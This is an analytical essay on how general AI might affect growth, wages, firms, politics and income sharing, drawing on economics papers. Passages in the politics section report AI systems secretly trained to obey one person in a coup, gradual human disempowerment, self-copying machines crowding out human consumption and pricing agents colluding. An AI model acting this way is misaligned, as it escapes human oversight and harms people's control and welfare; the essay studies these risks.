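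Whether these growth rates would mark a new era depends heavily on where one sets the threshold. The middle scenario falls short of the threshold in Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's published agenda, which is three to five times normal productivity growth. The extreme scenario easily passes it, at least for a year, but reaches only half of the 30 per cent output growth mentioned in the draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Growth of 30 per cent would be about ten times the Industrial Age average.

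By late 2026 the national figures showed no such break. That summer, Charles Jones still described American growth as stable at about 2 per cent. In September, Korinek and colleagues called AI's effects on the labour market relatively muted, even though its use had grown rapidly. Some of their reviewers partly disagreed, and thought even the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

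The lack of a break in growth so far is weak evidence against a later one. With Korinek and colleagues' values for mid-2026, AI would have raised American productivity by 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about a quarter of 1 per cent in total. Productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year, and statisticians often revise it by as much. The scenarios also start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. If Korinek and colleagues are right about the timing, the figures for 2028 and 2029 will be the first that can show whether the economy is growing as it did in the internet boom or is on its way to 15 per cent growth.

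## What would happen to wages, jobs and firms?

Faster growth would not necessarily raise pay. In the extreme scenario that Jack Clark presented in Bangkok, AI makes American output 32 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, but workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers as a group would then earn about as much as they would without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.59, compared with 0.60), and the owners of capital would get all the extra output. How individual workers fare depends largely on whether machines take over some of their tasks or all of them.

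### Some of the tasks or all of them

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of office worker whose routine tasks were well suited to computers. As computers spread, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their employment grew by 175 per cent. The likely reason is that computers took over the easier part of the accounting clerks' work, so employers wanted fewer clerks with more expertise. Inventory clerks lost the part that required expertise, such as working out prices, so many more people could do the job. The total wages paid to accounting clerks fell by about 5 per cent, while the total paid to inventory clerks rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

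Both groups kept some tasks that computers could not do. The worker in the earlier example makes a product that takes 100 one-hour tasks. If a machine does 90 of them for nothing, each hour of her work contributes ten times as much as before. Her pay could rise a great deal, provided the product's price doesn't fall much and few other people can do the remaining tasks. If the machine then learns the last ten, no employer will pay her more than the machine costs. Her wage could therefore rise for years as the machine improves and then fall sharply.

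In RAND's scenario for an economy of agents, the agents can also replicate themselves. People train for years to enter a well-paid occupation, but a firm could copy an agent as soon as it had the computing power, so a shortage of skill would no longer keep wages high.

Even an AI that knows as much as an expert may help ordinary workers if it can only give advice. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) describes a model by Enrique Ide and Talamàs in which workers pass the problems they cannot solve to someone more knowledgeable. In this model, an AI that can only give advice benefits less knowledgeable workers by helping them solve more problems. An autonomous AI, which can carry out projects by itself, competes with them for ordinary work and benefits the most knowledgeable instead. It also raises total output more, so a government would face a trade-off between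 high growth and equal pay.

### Routine workers and geniuses

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides knowledge workers into routine workers, who apply existing answers, and geniuses, who work out new ones. A paralegal who applies precedent to an ordinary case is a routine worker, and a senior lawyer who develops a new legal theory is a genius. The paper illustrates genius with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was asked how far a fly travels if it flies back and forth between two approaching cyclists until they meet. The shortcut is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so a fly going 15 miles an hour covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, but said he had summed the infinite series of ever shorter flights.

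In the model, questions lie along a line, and the firm already knows the answer to the one in the middle. The further a question is from the middle, the less that answer helps. At distance d, a routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q, and beyond distance q a routine worker can contribute nothing. A genius always finds the exact answer, but subtracting the effort of ηd² leaves a value of 1 − ηd². The values below use q = 0.25 and η = 2.

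| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Gain from using the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A manager with plenty of routine workers and few geniuses should assign the geniuses to the questions where they add the most value. In this example, those questions are at a distance of 0.25, the point where routine workers can no longer help. The hardest questions go unanswered because geniuses create more value elsewhere.

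AI geniuses change this in two stages. In the short run, managers keep their old rule and send the AI only the questions they would have given to a human genius. The human geniuses then move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they have the greatest advantage over the AI. If the AI's costs rise one and a half times as fast with distance as a human genius's (η = 3), the human's answer is worth 0.06 more than the AI's at a distance of 0.25 and 0.25 more at a distance of 0.50.

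In the long run, managers change the rule and give the AI routine questions too. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that routine workers may lose all their work if the AI becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius. In the example, the AI does not have to come very close to that efficiency. At a distance of 0.10, the AI's answer is worth 0.97 and the routine worker's is worth 0.60.

Two assumptions make this result look more certain than it is. The first is that the firm has enough AI to answer the easy questions. If computing power is scarce, people may still be cheaper for questions close to a known answer. The second is that a genius's answer helps only with the question at hand. Real firms write answers down, and each new one would give routine workers another point to work from. AI geniuses would therefore create routine work as well as take it over, and whether people got that work would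 again depend on the cost of computing power.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

That cost is central to a model by Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) defines AGI to mean that, for every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of computing power, or compute, can replicate what a person does. This includes physical work, because he assumes that computers can control whatever machinery it requires. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

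He calls work "bottleneck" if growth cannot continue without more of it, as with producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. The rest, which he calls "supplementary", includes crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics. Under his assumptions, machines eventually learn to do all the bottleneck work, and firms use them for it, though people may work alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.

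This seems to contradict comparative advantage, by which even a country that is worse at everything gains by specialising in what it is least bad at. People might specialise in some essential task and leave the rest to machines. Restrepo answers that the limited number of people would then limit the whole economy. As compute became more plentiful, it would eventually be worth using some of it on that task too.

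Wages need not fall to zero, however. Suppose it takes 100 units of compute to do what an accountant does in an hour, and each unit could produce 30 cents' worth of output elsewhere in the economy. An hour of her work then frees compute worth $30. Competing employers would bid her hourly wage up to $30, but no higher, because a machine could do the same work for that amount. Her wage would fall to zero only if compute had no other valuable use, and in the model more compute can always produce more of everything.

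Better software would not necessarily lower her pay either. If engineers halved the compute needed for every task, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and she would still earn $30. Her pay would fall if the compute needed to replicate her work fell faster than the compute needed to replicate other people's.

The labour share falls towards zero because wages stay the same while the economy keeps growing. Suppose all workers together can do as much work as 100 units of compute. At the same wages, they receive half of national income when the economy has 100 units, a tenth when it has 900, and a hundredth when it has 9,900.

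By Restrepo's figures, this could take a long time. He estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all existing computers together perform about 10^21, enough to match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. It has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace total wages would exceed income from compute for another 30 to 40 years. But jobs may need far less computing power than a brain has, as adding up a column of figures in a spreadsheet does. If most jobs are like that, the labour share could collapse much sooner.

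Restrepo also proves that total wages under AGI would be at least as high as before. A small group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so employers would have to pay them at least that much to stay. Some workers could still lose heavily, because the proof covers only the total. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and the AGI economy might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails, but expects the harm to be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of both, though this seems more plausible for energy than for land.

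The path to this economy could be smooth or abrupt. If developers already know how to automate a job but compute is scarce, firms automate its tasks gradually, starting with those that take the least compute. If compute is plentiful but the methods are missing, firms adopt each new method as soon as someone finds it. People who do tasks that machines cannot yet do may then earn a large premium for their scarce skill, and lose it suddenly when machines can do the last of those tasks.

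Restrepo also assumes that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He suggests that a patient who insists on a human therapist might change her mind if the alternative were a tireless system as good as the world's best therapists. Wages would have no such ceiling where people still insisted on a human. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services from other people, pay in those services would grow with the economy, and the labour share would never fall below a tenth.

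A speaker on the Dwarkesh Podcast doubted that such a share could last. He suggested to the economist Alex Imas that people pay human baristas but also buy goods from the automated economy, while machines don't buy coffee from humans. Money would therefore flow out of the human economy, which would become a shrinking part of the whole economy. This argument is strongest if automated firms reinvest most of their earnings in more machines. If their owners spend the profits on human services, much of the money returns to the human economy.

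### Competence and coordination

Imas now directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay published in October 2026, he, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg argue that tests of a single AI agent are a poor guide to when the economy will change, because most production takes place in organisations that compete with each other. Their model therefore has one threshold for competence, meaning skill at tasks such as programming, and another for coordination, meaning how well agents work together. Imas reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for AI far beyond people in both.

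*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses the same categories in its simulations. In the first, AI only matches the average person's competence and coordination. An all-AI firm works best with about seven copies. The wages of human specialists fall by 30 per cent, from 4.15 to 2.90, and those of human coordinators by 46 per cent, from 2.41 to 1.30. Employment does not fall, because firms that combine people with different strengths still outperform the AI. But firms can make as many copies of the AI as they like, which increases output and lowers its price, so people earn less for the same work.

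In the second simulation, the AI becomes superhuman at its tasks but no better at coordinating. Each copy produces more, but the best size for an AI firm is still about seven copies. A much cruder calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose n copies produce n × c^n, where c is the chance that any one copy avoids a misunderstanding that would ruin the project. If c is 0.87, total output is highest with seven copies. Doubling each copy's skill doubles the output of every team, so the best size is still seven. If c rises to 0.99, the best size is about 100.

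Better coordination therefore lets AI firms grow. In the limit, when the AI is far ahead in both respects, a single giant firm supplies the market. Human jobs can disappear gradually along the way. In one simulation, a firm cuts its human specialists from 4.58 to zero as AI competence rises to about 3.3 on the model's scale.

Imas concludes that researchers should measure coordination, which most benchmarks ignore, and that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. The first conclusion seems sound, but the second depends on wages adjusting freely, as they do in a simulation. Employers seldom cut existing staff's pay and find it much easier to stop hiring. If they respond to AI that way, young applicants will lose opportunities before anyone's wages fall.

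### Larger firms or smaller ones

Imas and his co-authors expect AI to let firms grow beyond their usual size limit, which the economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937. Firms exist because buying from the market involves the costs of finding suppliers, negotiating with them and enforcing contracts. Running a large organisation is also costly, so a firm grows only until doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it from outside. AI that coordinates well lowers the cost of organising work inside the firm, which favours larger firms.

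Shahidi and colleagues, in the NBER volume on transformative AI, propose a "Coasean Singularity". As the volume's editors, Agrawal and colleagues, summarise it, AI agents bring the cost of market transactions close to zero and the traditional boundaries of firms dissolve. A company whose agents could find, compare and monitor suppliers for almost nothing would have little reason to employ its own accountants or designers. But if AI reduces the cost of coordinating work inside firms faster, larger firms become more likely. Agents that work for the same owner have less reason to deceive each other than agents that bargain for rivals, which slightly favours larger firms.

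Large firms would still lose one of their oldest advantages, the ability to attract experts and organise work around them. Managers protect experts from routine problems because the experts' time is scarce and their knowledge is hard to pass on. Chatterji and colleagues give an example from 1985, when engineers at Matsushita could not get a home bread-making machine to knead dough properly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker to learn how he stretched and twisted the dough. She and the engineers then took another year to build the movement into the machine. An AI that had learned such a skill might also be unable to explain it, but its owner could pass it on by copying the model.

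If every firm can rent the same highly intelligent AI, it is hard for any of them to profit from being smarter than the others. The volume's editors conclude that the advantage would shift to firms with better data, relationships and physical assets. Chatterji and colleagues (Chatterji works at both OpenAI and Duke University) are less sure whether established or new firms would gain. New firms can design their work around AI from the start, while established ones have to rebuild procedures that many others depend on. But established firms may find it easier to get computing power and good terms from AI suppliers. Cheap AI could also let investors back more start-ups with the same money, since each would need fewer staff.

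### The power of AI suppliers

Restrepo assumes that markets are competitive. In the same volume, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton ask what happens if they are not. AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and its suppliers may also benefit from large networks of users and better data, all of which favours a few large suppliers. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise the chapter, workers in countries that import AI could suffer a "double harm": losing their jobs to AI, and losing purchasing power because the foreign supplier keeps most of the gains.

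Suppose a country's firms pay workers $100 million to do a job that AI could do for $20 million. If AI suppliers compete, the price falls to $20 million and the firms save $80 million. If the displaced workers find other jobs that pay $60 million, the country's income from these sources rises from $100 million to $140 million. A foreign monopolist could instead charge $95 million. The firms would still switch, since they would save $5 million, but that income would fall to $65 million.

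Using AI might not protect other firms from this. Chatterji and colleagues point out that a business could buy AI from a few powerful suppliers and sell to customers whose own AI agents constantly search for bargains. Its profits would then shrink however productive it became. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh warn that customers could instead be harmed, because sellers' AI agents could collude on prices on a scale that people could not manage.

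### The evidence so far

In October 2026, Imas wrote that the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged", despite exponential increases in what agents could do. But most of the detailed studies are older and concern the chatbots and coding assistants of 2023 to 2025.

The best-known sign of an effect concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records for millions of Americans to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with occupations in which it can do few. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for shocks that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall. The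 decline came mainly where people used AI to automate tasks. Pay changed much less than employment, which is the reverse of the order Imas predicts.

Critics have suggested other causes, such as the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm controls for shocks that affect all staff equally, but not for shocks that make the firm stop hiring junior programmers in particular. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT.

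In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They reported in 2025 that chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their time on average, and they ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent. This does not contradict the Stanford result, because if people aged 22 to 25 held 7 per cent of the jobs in an occupation, a 13 per cent fall in their employment would reduce the occupation's total employment by less than 1 per cent.

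The effects are small partly because many firms hardly use AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 per cent in September 2023 to about 9 per cent in mid-2025. Later that year the Bureau reworded the question to cover any business function, and the share roughly doubled, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or AI agents run a whole department.

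Software developers adopted AI early, and their output of code has grown much faster than their finished work. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that compared nearly 5,000 developers with and without an AI coding assistant. Those with the assistant completed about 26 per cent more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to approve. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reported in 2025 on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests but completed only 21 per cent more tasks, and reviews took 91 per cent longer. Faros AI found no clear improvement at the level of whole companies. The teams chose how much AI to use, so these figures are weaker evidence than the trials that AI caused the differences.

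The longer reviews fit the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) that the cost of automating work will fall faster than the cost of checking it, making checking the bottleneck for the whole economy. If firms skip the checks, they risk what Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy", in which much of the output only looks useful. For now, the need for checking gives experienced programmers more to do, as the older view of AI as a tool implies.

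On the whole, the data fit an economy of tools. The main exception is the fall in hiring of young workers, which fits *Genius on Demand* reasonably well, since beginners mostly apply existing answers and senior workers handle the cases those answers don't cover. The fall could also be an ordinary effect of partial automation, like the one that reduced the number of accounting clerks and raised their pay. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre found that many highly exposed American workers are well placed to adapt, but that 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are not.

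If general AI competed with people for all their tasks, the pay of experienced accountants and programmers would fall towards the price of the AI that could replace them. Pay would also fall in most other occupations that displaced workers tried to enter. Neither the payroll records nor the Danish survey showed this by 2025.

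## What would change in politics and social life?

Strikes give workers influence because employers need their labor, so a machine that could do all their tasks would reduce their influence as well as their pay. Governments have also needed people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Narrow AI has changed this very little, because a police force with better forecasts still needs officers.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

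Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions without any machine rebelling. They distinguish explicit influence, such as voting and boycotting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions can't run without them. A government that neglects its people's health and schooling eventually collects less tax and finds fewer capable recruits, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

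"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper, argues that competition could cause people to lose influence over the economy and the state. Firms that give AI more authority would outcompete firms that insist on human oversight, and governments would face similar pressure from rival governments. As AI did more of the work, more tax revenue would come from AI profits, and a government would gain less from educating its citizens or giving in to their demands. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. In the milder outcome, people would be comfortable and still vote, but decide very little. In the worst, AI systems would outcompete people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looked rich.

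*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because if progress stopped at machines that did nine-tenths of the work, the people who did the rest could still bring the economy to a halt.

The argument about taxes relies on an analogy with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and need less from their citizens. The evidence on these states is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross does find this effect after oil states nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains among the most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy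 before it found any. Many rich countries would also enter an age of general AI with elections and courts already in place.

People's rights don't depend only on their work, but their other protections are weaker than they look. Retired people do little paid work, and politicians are careful with pensions because retired people vote in large numbers. But pensioners also rely on the support of workers who expect to retire themselves. Shareholders control a company whether or not it employs anybody, but shares mainly protect the rich, since the wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. A court can order a government to pay a benefit to someone who has never had a job, but the order matters only if officials and, in the last resort, police and soldiers carry it out.

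Soldiers are a harder case, and Norway's example offers little reassurance, because oil money can buy soldiers' loyalty but has never removed the need for them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that no government can antagonise its security forces too much, since they may refuse orders or let it fall. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If a government could run its police and army with AI, nobody would be in a position to refuse its orders.

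Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state or the head of an AI company could seize power with very few human supporters. This could happen if the AI systems in government and the army obeyed one person, perhaps because developers had secretly trained them to, or if a small group had sole access to the most capable systems. Anyone attempting such a coup would still have to control buildings and streets, and would need people to do it unless they had capable robots or other autonomous weapons. A coup would also be much harder if the legislature, the courts and the opposition had equally capable AI of their own.

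Narrow AI can already do much of what is needed to monitor and influence people. Cameras recognise faces, and recommendation systems choose much of what billions of people read and watch. A narrow system can also transcribe every phone call, but officers must decide which conversations matter and what to do about them. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people, besides its informants, to watch a population of 16 million. Language models can already do some of the reading such surveillance requires. If a general system did all of it, the number of people a government could watch closely would depend on its computing power rather than on how many willing officers it could find.

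People can use their bargaining power to secure guarantees before they lose it. Hollywood's screenwriters did this on a small scale in 2023, when a strike of nearly five months won limits on how studios could use AI. A law or contract can outlast the bargaining power that produced it, but a government that no longer needed its citizens would risk less by repealing such a law.

### Hayek's case against central planning

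Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gave another reason for leaving decisions to ordinary people. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could have that information. The relevant facts, such as which lorry is half empty or which supplier has spare stock, are scattered among millions of people, who often can't put what they know into words. By the time a report reached the capital, the facts would have changed. In a market, people act on local knowledge and learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.

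Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case because it can turn local knowledge into data that a company can copy, and because it lets a headquarters process far more data. One of their examples is a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because that knowledge would still earn her money if she fell out with headquarters. While only she can have this knowledge, it is best for her to own the café. Once AI can record it, the chain may gain more if headquarters owns every café and coordinates them.

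For a chain of N similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, central ownership is better if:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 10 of them, coordination has to make extra effort 12 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. The required factor falls to 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, and to 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

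Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from older and much narrower technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell shop managers when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. So computers were helping to centralise decisions long before language models existed, at least in shops that sell much the same goods everywhere. General AI could extend this to knowledge that nobody has put in a database, such as how an experienced manager judges a supplier's excuses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations, but expect it to shrink.

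Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. In a franchise, headquarters often has the skills that are hardest to write down, such as marketing and managing supply chains, while much of the local manager's job is already in the manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, and might not need the franchise. Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person company worth a billion dollars. One person would make all the decisions, which looks like centralisation, but there might be many more companies. The decentralisation Goldfarb describes depends on wide access to capable AI, which he expects because personal computers, the internet and mobile phones all spread quickly.

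Even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right about firms, a government might still be unable to plan an economy. Their model concerns an organisation that can still buy and sell at market prices, and Goldfarb doubts that it supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. A planner would also have to know what people want, and people often discover this only when they see what something costs. Agrawal and colleagues think that if AI did make central planning efficient, the main question of political economy would be who controls the AI.

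### AI agents in markets and in law

Even in a decentralised economy, AI agents might do much of the buying and selling. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask how this would affect markets. Someone who sends an agent to buy a sofa can't list everything she cares about, so the agent will sometimes choose badly. If agents' mistakes are random and each buyer is small, the mistakes roughly cancel out. But if millions of agents share a bias towards one marketplace, prices no longer reflect what people want, and the price system Hayek described works less well.

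More searching doesn't always make up for such mistakes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for a suitable partner on people's behalf. When compatibility depends on many characteristics, a person does better by meeting two people than by having a slightly inaccurate clone search an unlimited number of other clones.

In a much darker model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish useful machines from those that mainly copy themselves, the self-copying machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. This resembles the worst outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it happens through ordinary buying and selling. The result is extreme, since in practice owners would probably notice that a machine produced nothing for them and switch it off.

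Some evidence already supports Hadfield and Koh's warning about collusion between sellers' agents. In experiments, pricing programs that learned independently settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Researchers found evidence of the same thing among German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Those programs were narrow, so collusion doesn't require general AI. It exposes a gap in competition law, which mostly prohibits agreements, because it is hard to prove an agreement between programs that never communicated.

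Existing law works fairly well for ordinary contracts involving simple programs. Most American states have electronic transactions laws under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the company's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

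That rule is harder to apply to a general agent that runs a business for months, because the agent may make commitments that its user didn't choose and couldn't have foreseen. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract. Developers can't specify everything they want, so they can't be sure what a trained agent is pursuing. If an agent causes harm and nobody can trace its owner, a court has no one to punish. The agent has no money to lose, and switching off one copy may leave thousands running. Hadfield and Koh therefore ask what legal infrastructure would give agents an incentive to behave well, and how the law should redraw the boundary of the firm. Legal scholars have suggested registering each agent to a responsible person, requiring insurance, and letting agents hold assets that courts could seize. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes designing the rules and incentives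 of agents' markets in advance to benefit society. These ideas are largely untested.

### Paying for original information

Both agents and planners need accurate information, and cheap AI could reduce the supply. Joseph Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman showed in 1980 that if market prices revealed everything investors knew, no investor would pay for information. *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) applies a similar idea to news. In its model, producers publish true or false stories and earn money from visits, and readers differ in how well they can tell the two kinds of story apart. AI makes information easier to process and pass on, but it threatens the producers' income and may make misinformation cheaper.

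Suppose an investigation costs a newspaper $100,000 and attracts a million visits worth 20 cents each. The newspaper makes a profit of $100,000. If 60 per cent of those readers read an AI summary instead of visiting, the remaining visits bring in only $80,000, so the newspaper doesn't investigate. An invented story that costs $100 needs only 500 visits to cover its cost, so it can still make a profit after losing most of its readers.

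Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet find that without adequate regulation, the amount of truthful information may fall while misinformation's share grows. The regulation they have in mind includes accountability, content moderation and the protection of intellectual property. Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth* describes three possible equilibria, in which truth prevails, truth and falsehood coexist, or the information ecosystem collapses. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the incentive to do good research will weaken unless AI companies have to pay for the journalism they take. In slides published by Columbia Business School, he is less certain about the overall effect, calling the answers ambiguous for both technical and economic reasons.

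Search engines and social networks were taking readers and advertising from newspapers before general AI, which might even relieve part of the problem. If a system could read the court records, analyse the accounts and phone the witnesses, an investigation that would have cost $100,000 and earned $80,000 might cost $5,000 and make a profit. Rivals could still copy the findings for free, so publishers would still investigate too little. But a complete collapse of investigative reporting seems less likely with machines that can do original research than with chatbots that only summarise it. The worst shortages would probably be of information that depends on being present at an event or persuading a frightened source to talk.

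### Purpose without paid work

Machines that did most of the work would also take away the sense of purpose that many people get from their jobs. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, looks for guidance in the automation of housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners saved labour, but at first people responded by expecting cleaner houses and more elaborate meals, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt that this work no longer had much point, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Many turned to education, civic life and paid work, and the share of women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century.

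Agrawal and colleagues summarise Stevenson's argument as three phases: job transformation, economic restructuring and existential reimagining. She expects the first to make office work more intense, as employers demand more output and set tighter deadlines. This seems plausible even with narrow tools. The comparison with household appliances helps less with the last phase, because many women found a new role in office jobs that a washing machine could not do, but general AI might. Stevenson therefore wants societies to give more recognition to people's roles as carers, neighbours, volunteers and artists. Germaine Greer made a related criticism of feminism, arguing that it should not simply replace perfect housekeeping with career success as the measure of a woman's worth.

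Evidence about people who stop working is mixed. Stevenson cites research finding that lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, cites a study finding that losing a job significantly raises the risk of death. But the dismissed workers also lost income and status against their will, while retired people usually have a pension and friends who have retired too. Lottery winners gain money without losing status, and Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes made Swedes more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. Most winners kept working, however, so this is better evidence about wealth than about not working. None of these groups lived in a society where hardly anyone had a job.

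Stevenson doubts that most Americans get their sense of meaning from work. According to the Ford School at the University of Michigan, she cites the finding that people in richer countries are less likely to say their lives have a purpose. This doesn't settle the matter, because people in poor countries also work, often for longer hours. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, who studied 132 countries, also found that the relationship between wealth and purpose disappeared once they took religion into account. A more useful Japanese government survey found that people's sense of *ikigai*, a reason for living, was more closely linked with volunteering and community life than with income. That is encouraging, although people who already have a sense of purpose may be more willing to volunteer.

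Marinescu thinks people's wages will be easier to replace than their sense of purpose. She borrows the philosopher John Danaher's worries that people may feel nothing they do makes a difference to the world, and that they may have fewer chances to do something valuable for others. Wages currently encourage people to be useful, and she suggests that people in a society without work might need some other incentive to pursue what matters to them.

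### Sharing the income

People who cannot earn a living need income before they can look for a new purpose, and growth alone may not provide that income in time. Stevenson draws this warning from Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose but real wages stagnated or barely grew. Many people spent their whole working lives in that period without benefiting.

Distribution also affects how much good the money does. Stevenson and Justin Wolfers find that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. An extra $20,000 a year doubles the income of someone who earns $20,000. For someone who earns $180,000, the same sum adds only about 15 per cent as much satisfaction.

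According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of their chapter, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose that governments first move from taxing wages to taxing consumption, and later tax autonomous AI systems directly. The best rate for the AI tax depends on how patient people are, presumably because a high rate gives them more now but leaves fewer machines to tax in future. Stevenson would lower taxes on workers and raise them on capital such as AI.

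A tax on capital income could raise large sums. In the extreme scenario for 2030, American output is about $44 trillion and owners of capital receive 55 per cent of it. An extra 20 per cent tax on that income would raise about $4.8 trillion, or roughly $14,000 a year for each American, if the tax did not reduce investment or drive it abroad. If growth were ordinary and capital's share smaller, the same tax would raise much less.

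Other proposals differ mainly in what people would receive. Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* (2025) lists several. Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels want to give everyone an ownership stake, which they call universal basic capital. Marinescu proposes a safety net that expands as job losses rise. Anna Yelizarova's "global dividend" would share the gains across borders, which matters most to countries without large AI companies to tax. At the DeepMind Institute, an essay forum started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas have evaluated eleven policies for addressing economic disruption from AI.

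No country has tried any of these on the scale that general AI might require. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but usually only one or two thousand dollars a year. In an American trial that Marinescu cites, researchers gave low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients' mental health improved at first, but this improvement had faded by the second year. They knew the payments would end, and they lived among people who still worked, so the trial could not show how a permanent income would change wages, prices or social expectations across a country.

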